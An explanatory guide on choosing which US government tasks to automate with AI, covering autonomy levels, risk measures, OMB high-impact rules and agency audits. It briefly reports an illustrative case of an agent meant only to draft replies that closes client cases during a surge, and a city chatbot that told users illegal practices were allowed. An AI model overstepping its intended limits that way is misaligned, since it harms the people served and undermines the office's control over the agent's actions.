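# Deciding which government tasks to automate with AI and which to automate only with great care

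## What it means to automate a government task

Government offices have used computers for clerical work for decades, from printing benefit checks to matching tax records. For most of that time, computers could take over only the steps that someone had written down as fixed rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) loosens that limit. Some AI systems learn from past cases to sort new ones or predict how they will turn out. Others, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, read and write ordinary text and can operate other software if they are connected to it. An office can therefore consider automating work that used to need a human reader, such as answering a letter or judging whether a claim meets the rules. Automating a task means letting a system complete it, including any decision or action involved, without a person doing it. Program managers largely decide which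 tasks to automate, and they tend to know the work better than they know AI.

US federal agencies report their separate uses of AI, called "use cases", to the White House Office of Management and Budget every year. Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), counted more than 3,600 of them at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Many are back-office chores, but others support benefits, medical care and law enforcement. Agencies labeled 445 of them "high-impact", the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Where agencies gave a status, nearly 60% of uses were still in a pilot or an earlier stage, so agencies probably haven't yet settled how much to hand over to AI in many of them.

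The total is a rough guide. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth at 105%, because it started from a lower 2024 count of 1,757. NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425, but a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had changed its reporting, not its actual use. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and about 9% of its entries are retired systems. It misses much everyday use as well, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in bulk. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in remarks quoted by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

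### Why the task is the unit of decision

A task is a piece of work with its own input, output and test of whether it was done right. In a hypothetical federal grants office, one task is checking applications for missing documents. The input is an application, the output is a list of missing documents, and anyone with the program's checklist can tell whether the list is correct. A grants specialist's job combines this task with others, such as answering applicants' questions and helping decide who gets the money. A mistake in awarding money does far more damage than a mistake in checking for documents.

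The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, makes the same distinction. Its *AI Guide for Government* tells leaders to expect AI to replace tasks within a job more often than the whole job. GSA's reason was that nearly all AI systems were narrow, each good at one thing. That reason no longer holds, since a single general-purpose model can now draft, translate, write code and search the web. The advice is still sound because the harm of a mistake, the chance of undoing it and the quality of the present human work vary from task to task within a job, so a single decision about the whole job would be wrong for some of its tasks.

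An entry in the federal inventory can also be too coarse. GovExec picked out one entry for a Department of Veterans Affairs "VoiceBot" for call centers. A phone system of that kind might tell callers the opening hours, look up the status of a claim, and change the bank account that receives a benefit. A single yes-or-no decision on the whole system would treat changing the bank account, which a thief would target first, the same as giving the opening hours.

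### From drafting to acting alone

Automation comes in degrees. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry has its own levels for self-driving. Four arrangements are enough for most office work. Suppose the invented grants office needs to send an applicant a letter asking for a missing budget form.

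| Arrangement | What happens to the letter |
|---|---|
| AI drafts for a person | A staff member asks for a draft, rewrites it as needed and sends it |
| Human approval ("human in the loop") | The system prepares the letter, and it goes out only after a staff member accepts it |
| Human supervision ("human on the loop") | The system writes and sends letters while a staff member watches and can step in |
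| System acting alone | The system writes and sends letters, and staff look at samples or complaints later |

Human approval and human supervision differ most when staff are too busy to read every letter. An unread letter stays in the queue if a person must approve it, but goes out if a person only supervises.

Human approval protects the applicant only if the reviewer checks the output carefully. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) sensibly requires a responsible person to confirm that the output is correct and fit for use, and to be willing to stand behind it. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a system's output when they should have caught its error, undermines this check. Cutting staff while the workload grows makes this bias more likely.

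How far along this range a system sits is for people to choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, made the point by taking one imaginary system, with the same model, tools and request throughout, and sketching how it could work at different levels of autonomy. At the lowest of their five levels the user plans the work and calls on the system for help; at the highest the user can only watch. A very capable system can still stop and ask before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded chore. A vendor's claim that a product is powerful is therefore no argument for letting it act alone. (Their labels need some care. The user they call an "approver" gives a green light only in specified risky situations, which is looser than human approval as the table describes it.)

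The range matters more for an AI agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot produces text and a person does whatever comes next, while an AI agent plans and takes actions through other software, so it can send the letter, update the record or close the case. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses scheduling a meeting as an example. An assistive tool suggests times and a person sends the invitations. A more autonomous tool drafts the invitation for approval. With delegated permission, an agent books the meeting from a one-line instruction and reports what it did. At the top level, the agent monitors people's calendars, moves the meeting within set limits when someone's plans change, and passes exceptions to a person.

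An agent has two separate settings, and an office can get either one wrong. Feng and colleagues call them agency, which depends on what the system can reach and change, and autonomy, which is how far it is designed to work without its user. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unattended all day has high autonomy and little agency. Another may have access to every system in the office but ask before each step. An agent can also do more than the office intended. In an illustrative case from the Government of Canada, a team thinks its agent only drafts replies to the public, but certain replies automatically mark a case as resolved in the ticketing software. During a surge, the agent triggers those closures, and some clients get incomplete service.

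### The three measures and the four outcomes

Three properties of a task do most of the work in deciding where on the range it belongs.

A task's criticality is how much harm results if it is done wrong, done late or not done at all. A typo in a staff newsletter briefly embarrasses someone, while a missed positive result at a public tuberculosis clinic can lead to a death.

Reversibility is whether the office can find and undo a mistake before the harm becomes permanent. A clerk can correct a wrong entry in a library's catalog a week later, but a records office that posts a confidential file online cannot make it confidential again.

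The human baseline is the measured speed, cost and error rate of the people who do the task now. A passport office can establish one by timing its clerks and rechecking a sample of their files, but not by relying on a manager's impression that the clerks are careful.

The Canadian guide combines two of these in a working rule. The Government of Canada wants a person to review or confirm any agent action that would send, publish, approve, spend or change a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. Australia relies less on approval. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, published in June 2026, offers human supervision as a suitable model for agents. Neither approach accounts for the human baseline, and an office that ignores it cannot tell whether the system it is checking performs better or worse than its staff.

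Each task has one of four outcomes. "Automate" means that the system completes the task alone, with routine spot checks afterwards. "Automate with great care" means that the system does the task with human approval or supervision and further safeguards. "Use AI only to assist" means that a person does the task and may use a system's drafts, summaries or searches. "Leave to people" means that the office does not use AI for the task.

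Assistance and approval differ in who does the work, though they can look identical on a screen because in both a person reads something that a system wrote. A specialist who reads the application, forms a view and uses an AI summary to check that she missed nothing is doing the task herself. If she reads only the summary and clicks "accept", the system is doing the task, regardless of how the procedure manual describes her role.

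### Two ways to choose wrongly

An office can automate a task that it should have guarded. It can also leave people on work that AI would do better.

News coverage tends to focus on the first error. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, reviewed the federal inventory and found many plans, disturbing on their face, to hand sensitive functions to AI. An inventory entry provides little basis for judging a particular system, and some entries describe plans that may never be carried out. Still, this kind of mistake can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices.

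The second error seldom leaves a record. Applicants have no incident to report when they wait five months for an answer that could have come in a day, or when a tired clerk misreads their file. Managers also have personal reasons to prefer this error, because they will hear about an AI project that fails but probably not about one they never started.

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argued that both errors are dangerous at the scale of the whole government. The essay, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cited evidence that the federal government lagged behind business, including that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen and gave three reasons to worry. A government without good AI tools may be unable to respond to problems that AI itself creates. It may also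 lose ground to companies and other groups that use AI better, and come to depend on them. Finally, slow adoption makes it more likely that agencies will rush to adopt AI in a later crisis, cutting corners on testing when the systems are more powerful.

Vaintrob argued that adopting AI too quickly is also dangerous. People who control the systems could use them to subvert government decisions, agencies could trade reliability for efficiency where they should not, and rival countries could speed up their own programs in response. No single measure sets the pace of adoption across the government, so Vaintrob recommended judging each one separately, drawing a clear line between low-risk and high-risk uses, and keeping safeguards few and light enough that agencies will not drop them in an emergency.

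The most damaging objection from the essay's readers is that it offers a plausible argument but no data for its claim that gradual adoption is safer. An office that starts early does have time to train people and test systems, but nobody in the exchange gave a case where this made the difference. One critic also asked why a conspicuous failure would push agencies toward AI. It might if AI did not cause the failure. For instance, political leaders could demand fast modernization after a foreign break-in to outdated government computers.

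Other objections concerned power. One was that a more effective government is not clearly better if it works against its own citizens. Another was that a government that relies on AI companies may hesitate to regulate them, and its purchases add to their revenue. The reply to this second objection was that suppliers can influence an agency even more easily when it has no AI expertise of its own. Both effects seem real, and the exchange did not settle which is larger.

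Most of this dispute is too broad to help a grants office decide whether to automate its document check, but the worry about dependence does apply. The Government of Canada warns that staff who keep passing decisions to agents lose practice and become slower to notice errors. An office in that position would struggle to take a task back. The case for sorting tasks one at a time holds even if Vaintrob's forecast of a crisis is mistaken, because a blanket push and a blanket ban would each be wrong for some tasks.

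### Who decides in a U.S. agency

The decision starts in the program office. GSA makes the units that carry out the agency's mission responsible for finding problems for AI to solve. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB memo M-25-21), which sets current federal policy, Vought (2025) told agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of an AI use. He encouraged agencies to choose officials who answer for the mission outcome. In many offices that will be the program manager, who may therefore both propose the project and accept its risk.

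Each agency also has a chief AI officer, who keeps the inventory, sets the process for deciding which uses count as high-impact, and can overrule a program that thinks its use doesn't qualify. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy recast these officers as "change agents", charged with promoting lower-risk AI as well as containing the dangers of higher-impact uses. A program manager who wants a skeptical reading should probably also consult the lawyers and the privacy and security staff. Vought required the larger agencies to include all of them on an AI governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent.

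Security staff also have a separate say. Accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace the ordinary authorization that any federal information system needs, so an agent that will log in to the grants database needs both. A manager also cannot assume that the full oversight structure exists. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general had found, nearly eighteen months after Vought's memo, that the agency needed a governance board and better classification of its high-impact uses.

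## Listing the tasks and removing those that need no AI

Following a real case through an office gives a fuller list of its tasks than job descriptions do, because job descriptions tend to leave out the dull ones. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK civil service job adverts and cautioned that adverts exist to attract strong applicants. In their experience, adverts most often leave out routine administration, which is also the work an office is most likely to automate.

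### Following one case from arrival to closure

A program manager can go through a recently closed case with the people who handled it. For each task, they record what came in, which earlier results the person relied on, what the person had to decide, what went out and who received it. The manager also needs to review cases with appeals, late payments and corrections, because these involve tasks that a smooth case does not.

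In *Five Questions to Ask Before Adopting AI in Government*, the nonprofit Code for America recommended interviewing both caseworkers and the people who use a service to find where a process causes trouble. Asking staff only where they already use AI would give a lopsided list, because that use seems to be concentrated in one kind of task. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reported that public employees in several countries said they used generative AI mainly for administrative work such as reading, writing and editing documents.

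The invented grants office awards money to local organizations. Six of its tasks would look like this after such an exercise:

| Task | Input | Decision | Output | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing mail | An email or letter | Who should handle it | The message in someone's queue | Whoever handles the message next |
| Checking applications for missing documents | An application and the checklist | Whether each document is there | A list of missing documents | Staff who reject ineligible applications |
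| Answering applicants' questions | A question and the program's rules | What the rules mean for this applicant | A reply | The applicant |
| Rejecting ineligible applications | An application, the list of missing documents and the eligibility rules | Whether the applicant may compete | A rejection letter | The applicant and the panel that picks winners |
| Releasing payments | An approved award and bank details | Whether the money is due, and to which account | A payment | The grantee |
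| Suspending staff accounts flagged as compromised | A security alert | Whether the alert justifies locking a colleague out | A locked account | Everyone who needs that colleague's work |

Suspending an account starts with a security alert, so the task would never appear in the history of an application. The manager has to trace more than one type of case to find it.

The last column matters because an error in one task can cause harm through another, which is easy to miss when looking at each task alone. If the mail system sends an applicant's budget form to the wrong queue, the document check will list the form as missing, and the office may then reject a complete application. A false security alert that locks out the payments officer on the last day of the month delays payments to grantees.

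### How large a task should be

A task defined too broadly has the same fault as the "VoiceBot" entry in the federal inventory. If the office listed "screening applications" as one task, a manager might judge the whole task by the document check and let a system handle the rejections too.

Something similar can happen when a small step looks harmless because nobody has checked where its output goes. In 2025, officials of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) reviewed grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Miami Herald reported that one of them testified he had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion without defining the term or knowing how ChatGPT interpreted it. The results went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's staff, and the government terminated more than 1,400 awards. Bloomberg Government's *Mass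 Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* put their value at over $100 million.

Labeling short descriptions is clerical work in most offices, but these labels helped decide who lost a grant, which is a good reason to trace each output to its final use before calling a task minor. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful, mainly on grounds that would apply equally if people had written every label. She found that the government had discriminated by viewpoint and, according to SDNY Blog, that the DOGE officials had no statutory authority to choose which grants to end. The case therefore provides little evidence about ChatGPT's accuracy.

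Pieces can also be too small. An office could split the document check into opening the file, reading each page, matching pages to the checklist and writing up the result. Someone might do each step correctly and still produce a wrong list, for example because the budget form was on page 40 of another attachment. If four people or systems each handle one step, nobody is responsible for making sure the list is correct.

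Very small pieces also need more handovers, which is a reason to use larger ones. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI at the lowest cost. In the model, when AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last output, so adding a step to the chain adds no checking. In the paper's example, reviewing a report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it, although AI is more likely to have made a mistake somewhere in the longer chain. The lowest-cost plan can therefore give AI a step that a person would do better.

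Demirer and colleagues also compared the model with data on business processes and occupations. The steps that AI performed were next to one another far more often than chance would predict. A grants office should probably expect the same pattern. Once a system routes the mail and checks the documents, letting it send the rejections as well will look as if it adds almost no cost. The model counts the firm's production costs but not an applicant's loss from a wrongful rejection. The task list should therefore keep any decision that affects someone outside the office separate from the steps before it, even where merging them would save money.

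A reasonable rule is that a task is the right size when one named person can be held responsible for its output and its possible mistakes are about equally serious.

A chatbot can produce a first draft of the list, but it will tend to divide the work into smaller tasks than a person would. When Ledingham and colleagues compared the two on 200 job descriptions, the model extracted an average of 12 tasks from each and a human reviewer extracted eight. They thought the extra tasks might give a more detailed picture of the work, but in one of their examples these included playing "a key role in project governance", which has no output that anyone could check. A manager should strike out entries like that.

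### What researchers found across a whole government

The best-known attempt to do this at scale is *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It lists 377 services that UK central government offers to citizens and businesses, and estimates that they handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these come from a single service that checks whether a vehicle is taxed. The researchers set aside services that only give information and those they could not classify or open. That left 201 services in which officials have to make a decision, with about 143 million transactions a year.

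For each of the 201 services, a researcher read the web page, followed the application as an applicant would, and inferred what officials must do to process it. The researcher then picked matching entries from an international catalog of 193 task descriptions. Services had seven tasks on average, most often filing or verifying information. Straub and colleagues treated a task as routine if it was repetitive and governed by rules, following an economic theory that such work is easier to turn into a computer program. They called a service highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. The 149 services that met this threshold accounted for 84% of the 143 million transactions. Saving one minute on each of those transactions would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually.

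The 84% includes a good deal of work that ordinary software could do, since a task that a programmer can write down as fixed rules may not need AI. The researchers also had no measure of how much the departments had already automated. And the score measures how regular the work is without accounting for how much harm a mistake would do. A service with eight tasks reaches the threshold if six are routine, even if one of the other two is refusing someone a benefit.

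Straub and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They did desk research without the departments' help, gave every task in a service equal weight because they had no data on how long tasks took, and covered only new applications to central government. They also suspected that the distinction between routine and non-routine work was becoming less useful. Of 20 services with relatively few routine tasks, they rated 14 as having medium potential for generative AI and one as having high potential. A follow-up by the Turing Institute and partners used diaries of how public employees spend their time. According to Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, it estimated that generative AI could support about 41% of public sector work time. That estimate uses a much looser test than whether AI could do the work alone.

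Ledingham and colleagues used AI models in place of researchers' judgment. One model extracted the tasks from 283,484 job adverts published between 2018 and 2026. Eight models then estimated what fraction of each task current AI could perform, and the researchers averaged the answers. The average across the civil service was 36%. The results strongly support deciding task by task what to automate, because about 65% of the variation in the estimates was between tasks within the same role, while a role's profession and grade together explained only 4%.

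On a sample of 71 tasks, the models' average score closely tracked the average of 15 human experts (a correlation of 0.89), but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. The models' scores differed most for junior clerical work, where some scored a task near zero and others high, depending on whether the model treated the task as needing a person to be physically present. When the researchers rescored a sample with older versions of two of the models, the scores fell by about 0.1 and the ranking of roles changed considerably. An office that uses such scores should record when they were made and expect to redo them.

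The study also included an experiment on 80 teams with 1,256 posts. The researchers assumed that each team would lose one post and had a model choose which. The model then had to protect any task in that role that still needed a person, using four tests:

- someone must be physically present
- a specific person must hold the accountability or legal authority
- the work depends on trust built through a continuing relationship
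- the work requires judgment on a contested value, with no single correct answer

After that, the model marked the team's other tasks that AI could take over, regrouped the rest into new roles and filled any spare time. It merged overlapping roles in 66 of the teams, so the number of distinct roles fell by 17.7% while the number of posts fell by only 6.4%. It cut no senior posts, but junior posts fell by 13.6%. Much of the new work it proposed was overseeing AI output.

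These proposals come from a single run per team, and no manager or postholder reviewed them. The pattern is still a useful warning, because people in junior posts learn the work they would later have to oversee. A program manager can also use the four tests as a first pass, but the tests miss some dangerous tasks, such as posting files to a public website.

### Dropping, simplifying and using ordinary software

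Before asking whether AI could do a task, the office should ask whether anyone needs to do it. Code for America's first question is "Should we be doing this?" Two US security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), also advise considering whether to remove low-value processes.

Agencies can probably remove a fair amount of work. In 2024, the UK's Office for National Statistics ran a pilot survey in which public sector workers kept diaries of their working days, and they often named administrative activities as inessential to their roles. *Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025) drew on the 1,915 responses and reported that workers thought 41% of the time they spent completing and processing forms was too much, and that over 20% of their time in meetings was not important. Nguyen mostly saw this as an opportunity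 for AI to process the forms and summarize the meetings. But a form may take too long because it has too many questions, and an agency that automates it will keep collecting answers it doesn't use. The diaries record only what workers thought, and auditors may need a form that seems pointless to a clerk, so a manager should check why a step exists before removing it.

If the task has to stay, ordinary software may be enough. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and staff can test it and trace its errors. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, lists alternatives to common government uses of AI. An agency that wants a website chatbot could instead write a better FAQ page or offer a menu of fixed answers. One that wants AI to detect fraud could use simple rules to flag odd claims, or prevent some fraud by requiring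 a second proof of identity at login.

AI can also help to build the ordinary software. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Tasks* (2026), from the Canada School of Public Service, describes a team that had to extract five years of figures from hundreds of PDF reports. An analyst with no coding experience used ChatGPT to write scripts that did this. He built the system in two weeks, and it ran twenty times faster than the manual process. The office can test a script thoroughly before relying on it, whereas a chatbot reading each report might make a new mistake each time. Someone who can read code should still review the script.

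CSPS also offers four questions for picking tasks: whether the work follows a consistent process, whether it comes up often, whether people regularly make mistakes in it, and whether it takes a lot of time. These questions are good for finding work worth speeding up, but not for judging whether a task is safe to hand over, since the answer to all four could be "yes" for releasing payments.

In the invented grants office, none of the six tasks disappears, but each gets smaller:

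| Task | What the office can change without AI | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Routing mail | Have senders choose a topic on a web form | Letters and free-form emails |
| Checking for missing documents | Block submission until every slot has a file | Telling whether each file is the right document |
| Answering questions | Rewrite confusing instructions and publish common answers | Unusual situations |
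| Rejecting ineligible applications | Close the form at the deadline and screen out barred types of applicant | Rules that take interpretation |
| Releasing payments | Match the amount and account number to the award record | Mismatches and changed bank details |
| Suspending accounts | Require two-step login, and lock accounts on a few unmistakable signs | Ambiguous alerts |

The cases left after removing those that need no AI are harder, on average, than the full mix. Accuracy figures measured on the full mix, whether for a vendor's system or for the staff, will therefore overstate accuracy on the remaining cases.

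### The AI Fit Assessment

For the remaining tasks, Srinivasan and Laird propose four criteria, which they call the AI Fit Assessment. An agency applies them to a specific use of a specific AI system after defining the problem and measuring current conditions.

**Evidence base.** The agency looks for evidence that this type of system works in a similar setting and does better than the alternatives, including those without AI. It is a warning sign if neither the agency nor the vendor can supply any. Another is a plan to predict how people's lives will turn out, such as who will commit another crime, because Srinivasan and Laird consider AI poor at such predictions. Their examples of failure include a California system for detecting fraudulent benefit claims during the pandemic, which led the state to invalidate 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate.

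**Data quality.** The data should be accurate, complete and representative of the people the system will affect, and the agency needs a legal and ethical right to use it for this purpose. One red flag is a risky proxy, such as treating a family's use of public services as a measure of its stability. Srinivasan and Laird wrote this criterion largely for custom-trained systems, and say that AI needs massive datasets. An office that buys a general-purpose model will seldom train it, so it should check that the rules and records given to the model are correct and up to date.

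**Organizational readiness** covers money, computing infrastructure, a process for reviewing AI, and staff who can question a vendor's answers. Serious doubts among the employees who would work with the system are also a red flag, because those employees may know something about the task that isn't on the list.

In a risk assessment, the agency decides how much risk it will accept, then estimates how likely and how severe harms would be, such as harms to civil rights, privacy and safety. The agency should stop if the system would break the law, or if the agency has no plan for reducing the risks it has found.

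The agency then compares the AI system with the other options and repeats the exercise after buying, testing and deploying it. Srinivasan and Laird provide no scoring scale and leave each agency to write its own rubric, so two agencies could answer every question identically and reach different decisions. Agencies may also judge the non-AI options, including keeping the present process, by whatever method they used before. A slow, error-prone process could therefore survive because nobody examined it as closely as the AI system.

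The grants office can apply the criteria to the task of answering applicants' questions. The evidence is worrying, because a chatbot that New York City launched for small businesses in 2023 sometimes told users that illegal practices by landlords were allowed. The office's data is adequate only if someone keeps the program rules up to date, and its readiness depends on whether that person has the time. The main risk is that an applicant acts on a wrong answer and misses a deadline. Srinivasan and Laird describe a compromise in which the model interprets the question but can reply only with answers that staff wrote in advance. This would prevent the model from inventing rules, though it could still pick the wrong answer.

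## Tasks that federal rules already single out for care

Federal rules settle part of the decision for some of the tasks remaining on the list before the manager rates any of them. The most important rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from OMB Director Vought, which says agencies must apply seven safeguards to any high-impact use of AI or stop that use. Older laws also limit who may make certain decisions, whatever technology is used.

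M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies that the memo overrides OPM's guidance if the two conflict. OMB added to it in December 2025 with a memo that requires agencies to check their language-model contracts against the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" (Government Executive, 2025). That memo governs what agencies buy, not which tasks need safeguards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration also issued an order on very advanced AI in September 2026. A manager should ask the agency's chief AI officer whether the order has changed the agency's procedures.

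### Which uses count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- their access to critical government resources or services
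- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

OMB also listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Several are not office work, such as controlling traffic or moving industrial robots. A program office is more likely to encounter deciding who gets or keeps a benefit, detecting fraud, screening job applicants, and translating exchanges that directly inform a decision. Staff could easily overlook translation because they may see it as a convenience. A program can rebut the presumption, but an official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

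The category depends on the phrase "a principal basis", which Vought did not define. The "a" means that an output can qualify even if the official also weighed other things. Brookings paraphrased the test as "the principal basis", which would set a higher bar. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. According to a footnote, though, AI can help with part of a high-impact process without its output becoming a principal basis for the result.

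A manager who isn't an AI specialist can work through the definition with four questions:

1. Does the system do more than follow rules that people wrote? If not, it is ordinary software and M-25-21 doesn't apply.
2. Who could gain or lose something because of the output, and does it fall under one of the six headings above?
3. If someone deleted the AI's output from the file, could the official still justify the decision from evidence that he or she had actually examined? If not, the output is probably a principal basis.
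4. Is the use on OMB's list of 15? If it is, and the program still thinks that it doesn't qualify, who will put the reasons in writing?

Suppose the invented grants office buys a language model that reads each application, compares it with the eligibility rules and drafts a rejection letter. The system is AI, and a rejected organization loses access to a program. If a specialist signs the letter only because the model found the applicant ineligible, the use is high-impact. If she reads the application and the rules and reaches her own conclusion, the office can argue that the use isn't high-impact, but the system will have saved her much less time.

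Routing mail normally falls outside the category, because a person still reads the letter and decides what to do about it. That changes if the system also closes messages it classifies as spam, since an applicant's appeal could disappear before anyone sees it. A misrouted budget form that leads to a wrongful rejection is a harder case. The principal-basis test probably doesn't cover it, because the routing was never anyone's reason for rejecting the applicant. The office can reduce this risk by having someone search for a missing form before sending a rejection letter.

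The document check can also become high-impact. If staff use the list of missing documents to reject applicants without further review, the list is a principal basis for the rejection.

### The seven minimum practices

If the grants office used AI to reject ineligible applications, it would have to follow all seven practices. The right-hand column gives an invented example of how it could do so.

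| Practice | What the agency must do | What the grants office might do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for realistic results and plan for the risks. If the vendor keeps the model closed, send it test cases and study the answers | Run last year's applications through the system and investigate every disagreement with the correct result |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits compared with the present process, data, possible harms, costs and dates for reassessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments, and the official who accepts the risk signs | Ask a colleague from another program to review the assessment before the manager signs |
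| Monitoring | Keep testing, and have people review the system periodically | Recheck a sample of rejections monthly and whenever the eligibility rules change |
| Training | Train and assess operators on this particular system | Have specialists practice on files with known errors |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Hold each letter until a specialist confirms the reason in the application |
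| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Review disputed rejections before the panel picks winners |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Put a contact for complaints in each letter |

These practices leave much to the agency's judgment. OMB set no maximum error rate and qualified several of the practices with phrases such as "where feasible." The oversight practice doesn't require a person to approve every decision. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person would be impracticable. The agency must still decide how people will oversee such a system and who is accountable for it.

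Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had implemented the practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function. Agencies can therefore use AI for high-impact tasks if they comply, but complying takes work, which the manager should budget for before buying a system.

One of the two exceptions covers pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. A system that handles every application for two years would be hard to defend as a pilot. During a pilot, the agency must let people who deal with the system opt out where possible, and it must still apply the practices where practicable.

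The other exception is a waiver. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Lack of time is not a ground for a waiver. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

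### What inventories and audits show

Judging by their own records, many agencies appear not to have been ready. Brookings found that in the 2025 inventories, the entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. A blank field doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, and agencies filed these inventories before the deadline.

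After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported mixed compliance across 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among the agencies that had posted no update.

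Audits give better evidence because auditors ask for documents. The Agriculture Department inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covered eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions. The department's technology office had not performed or documented the required reviews of these uses. The inspectors chose the eight deliberately, so this result can't be generalized to the department's other uses. They also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational uses had gone live without the ordinary security authorization.

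An agency can also avoid the requirements by relabeling a use. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Most of the matched uses that the Biden administration's rules had flagged kept an equivalent label, but 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department also removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot products in its April 2026 update.

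Some of these changes may be correct, since most uses of an office chatbot don't affect anyone's rights. But a product's label can obscure risky uses. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots that medical staff could use with patient information. Of 135 prompts that staff shared with one another, 79 were clinical, and many were for drafting notes or summarizing care. VA had labeled a dedicated note-taking tool high-impact but not the chatbots, which its leaders compared to search engines. The inspectors concluded, in a passage quoted by FedScoop, that the leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation had influenced their oversight decisions. VA agreed to a recommendation to evaluate the chatbots as high-impact.

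A program manager should therefore ask staff which tasks they use a chatbot for, and classify each one. The manager may not be able to rely on a central list. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reported that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024.

### The hard case of hiring

Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. But OPM's director, Kupor (2026), advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including screening résumés, checking minimum qualifications and summarizing candidates. OPM wants faster hiring. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that hiring someone takes 87 days on average and that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

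Kupor reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI-assisted result, the official's own review justifies the decision. The AI output informs the decision but is not a principal basis for it. Kupor added that a human signature is not enough. The official has to examine the applicant's whole package, including the source documents, and must be able to reach the same result from them. If officials in practice just approve what the AI produced, or if their recorded reasons for rejecting an applicant only restate the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

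He extended this reasoning to systems that rate, rank or score candidates. Each score must be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. An official must also be able to review how the system arrived at the score, though a summary may be enough. If nobody can trace the score, the use is probably high-impact even if a person certifies the score.

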